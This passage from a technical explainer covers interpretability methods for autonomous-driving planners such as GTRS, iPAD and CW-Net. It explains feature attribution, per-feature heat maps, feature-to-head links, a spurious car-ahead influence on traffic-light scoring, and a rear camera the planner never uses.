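Here $R_{\text{out}}$ is the amount to divide among $m$ features, and $c_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$, which is its activation $z_i$ multiplied by its weight in the next layer. Suppose the scoring module were a single layer and gave the braking path in the dusk scene a score of 2.0, using three features with invented values:

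| Feature | Activation | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked vehicle | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Left-turn markings | 3.0 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Person at the road edge | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The parked vehicle feature is the most active, but the braking path scores high because of the person feature. A display of activations alone would rank the person feature last.

Motzkus and Bernhard found a similar mismatch in a real scene from GTRS, where the rankings by activation and by attribution differed significantly. Feature 162, which responds to yellow markings at left turns, was highly active because the car could have turned left there, but its attribution was negative because the planner had chosen to go straight. Activations and attributions also vary between candidate paths, so an engineer can ask which features counted towards braking and which towards driving on.

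This distinction would help with a planner that copies the car's recent motion. A feature that follows the car's speed almost perfectly only shows that the speed reached the last layers. If that feature also had a large attribution, while the features that respond to pedestrians and vehicles had small ones, that would suggest the planner is hardly using its cameras. But a feature can mix information from several streams, so the engineer should still blank the cameras to check.

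### From a feature to the images and the score

Motzkus and Bernhard trace each feature back to where it comes from in the images. They start from the score of the chosen path and pass its relevance back to the feature layer, where they set the relevance of all features but one to zero. They then pass the remaining relevance back to the camera images and motion data. This produces a separate heat map for each feature, while an ordinary saliency map adds them all together.

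In the scene with the left-turn markings, features 191 and 170 both highlighted the car ahead. GTRS receives images from two moments side by side, and each feature highlighted the car in an image from a different moment. The planner apparently represents the same car separately at the two moments. An ordinary heat map would have shown two bright cars but not this separation.

These maps still have many of the problems of other heat maps. A feature may describe the layout of a whole scene, the weather or the light, none of which is confined to one part of the image. It may also come entirely from the motion data, not the images. In GTRS, the convolutional layers also create a bright patch in the centre of the image that can hide the real signal. The researchers therefore treat the maps as additional evidence for a feature's name. A stricter check would be to mask the highlighted region and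 see whether the feature's activation falls.

In the other direction, GTRS has a separate output, or head, for each part of its score, such as progress, collisions and obeying traffic lights. To link features to heads, the researchers first estimate every link with a gradient:

$$\alpha_{h,i} = \frac{\partial f_h}{\partial z_i}\,(z_i - \bar{z}_i)$$

Here $f_h$ is the output of head $h$ and $\bar{z}_i$ is the feature's average over the dataset. If a head's output rises by 0.5 for each unit of a feature whose activation is 3 and whose average is 1, the estimate is 1.0. For the most promising features, the method then sets the activation to its average and recomputes the head's output. This is masking with the average as the baseline, and it is much faster than masking pixels because only the part of the planner after the feature layer has to run again. Finally, the method keeps the links that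 are strong relative to the strongest one for the same head.

The procedure changes one feature at a time, so it can miss evidence that several features share. Motzkus and Bernhard think the several features for a car ahead are partly redundant. Testing whole groups of features would solve this problem, and the researchers had already grouped them.

### A traffic-light score that depends on the car ahead

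The links showed that features for a car ahead influenced every head of GTRS, including the one that predicts whether a path obeys traffic lights. This looks like a mistake. The researchers conclude that the planner has learned a correlation, because a car close in front often means a junction or a red light. A planner that relied on this could misjudge a red light when its car is first in the queue.

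It is unclear how serious the mistake is. The researchers used only the ten most active scenes for each feature. Their rule for keeping links is also relative, so if they applied it only to the car-ahead features, every head would keep at least one link, however weak. The finding that all the heads depend on those features would then partly follow from the rule. The influence could also be harmless if the planner mainly relies on the light itself. A direct test would compare the traffic-light score for the same red light with and without a car in front.

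A second result is more convincing because it compares two conditions. The same features influenced the collision heads much more strongly on paths that would probably hit the car ahead than on the planner's preferred paths. A planner that links a car ahead to collision risk should behave this way.

Engineers can switch off a known harmful feature without retraining. Motzkus and Bernhard report that suppressing features linked to errors measurably improved collision avoidance, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. Switching off a car-ahead feature entirely would be risky, since the collision heads depend on it. The researchers suggest changing which features can influence which heads, so an engineer could cut only the link to the traffic-light head. Even that would remove a useful cue, because a stopping car sometimes reveals a red light hidden by a lorry.

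### An unused camera

Features can also show which sensors a planner uses. When Motzkus and Bernhard removed the rear camera from iPAD, no feature's activation changed, and they found no measurable gradient from the planner's output to that camera. A zero gradient alone could result from saturation, as with the pedestrian who gets a zero score because she is in plain view, but masking the camera also indicates that the planner doesn't use it.

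An engineer could have learned most of this by blanking the camera and comparing the trajectories. But an unchanged trajectory wouldn't show whether information from the camera reached the planner's last layers, because a planner could detect a car approaching from behind and still keep to the same path. Its features would change in that case. iPAD's features didn't, so nothing from the rear camera seems to reach its last layers.

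The researchers suggest leaving the camera out or changing the training so that the planner has to use it. They suspect, but haven't tested, that other planners trained on NAVSIM also ignore it. If most of the recorded decisions depend on what is in front of the car, training does little to make the network use the view behind the car, although a driver changing lanes would want to check it.

### From a concept back to its cause

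Both methods leave most of the network unexplained. CW-Net can show that the car stopped because the scene resembled training scenes with a stopped vehicle, but Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show why the planner treated them as similar. They suggest combining concepts with prototypes, which are specific training examples that an engineer could compare with the current scene. For the stop near the cone, a prototype might show a street with the same kerb or row of parked cars.

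Attribution methods could trace the cause more directly by using the concept as their target. A concept's value is a single number that can rise or fall and has a gradient, so it avoids the problems of measuring how far a trajectory moved. At the cone, the engineer would try to explain the value of "approaching stopped vehicle" for one fixed path. If the path weren't fixed, removing an object could change the concept's value just by changing the plan.

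The planner's symbolic input makes this quick. If the scene contained 50 road users and map elements, removing each in turn would take 50 forward passes, or 2.5 seconds at 50 milliseconds each. The object whose removal lowered the concept's activation most would be the best candidate for the phantom vehicle. If no single removal had an effect, the engineer could remove groups of neighbouring objects.

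The search would end at the perception module, which has already merged the camera and lidar data into objects. If a false detection were the cause, the engineer would have to explain it separately, for example by masking image regions and lidar voxels. In an end-to-end planner such as GTRS, the engineer could use masking to trace a feature directly to the camera images, but this would again take thousands of passes, and someone would still have to interpret the feature.
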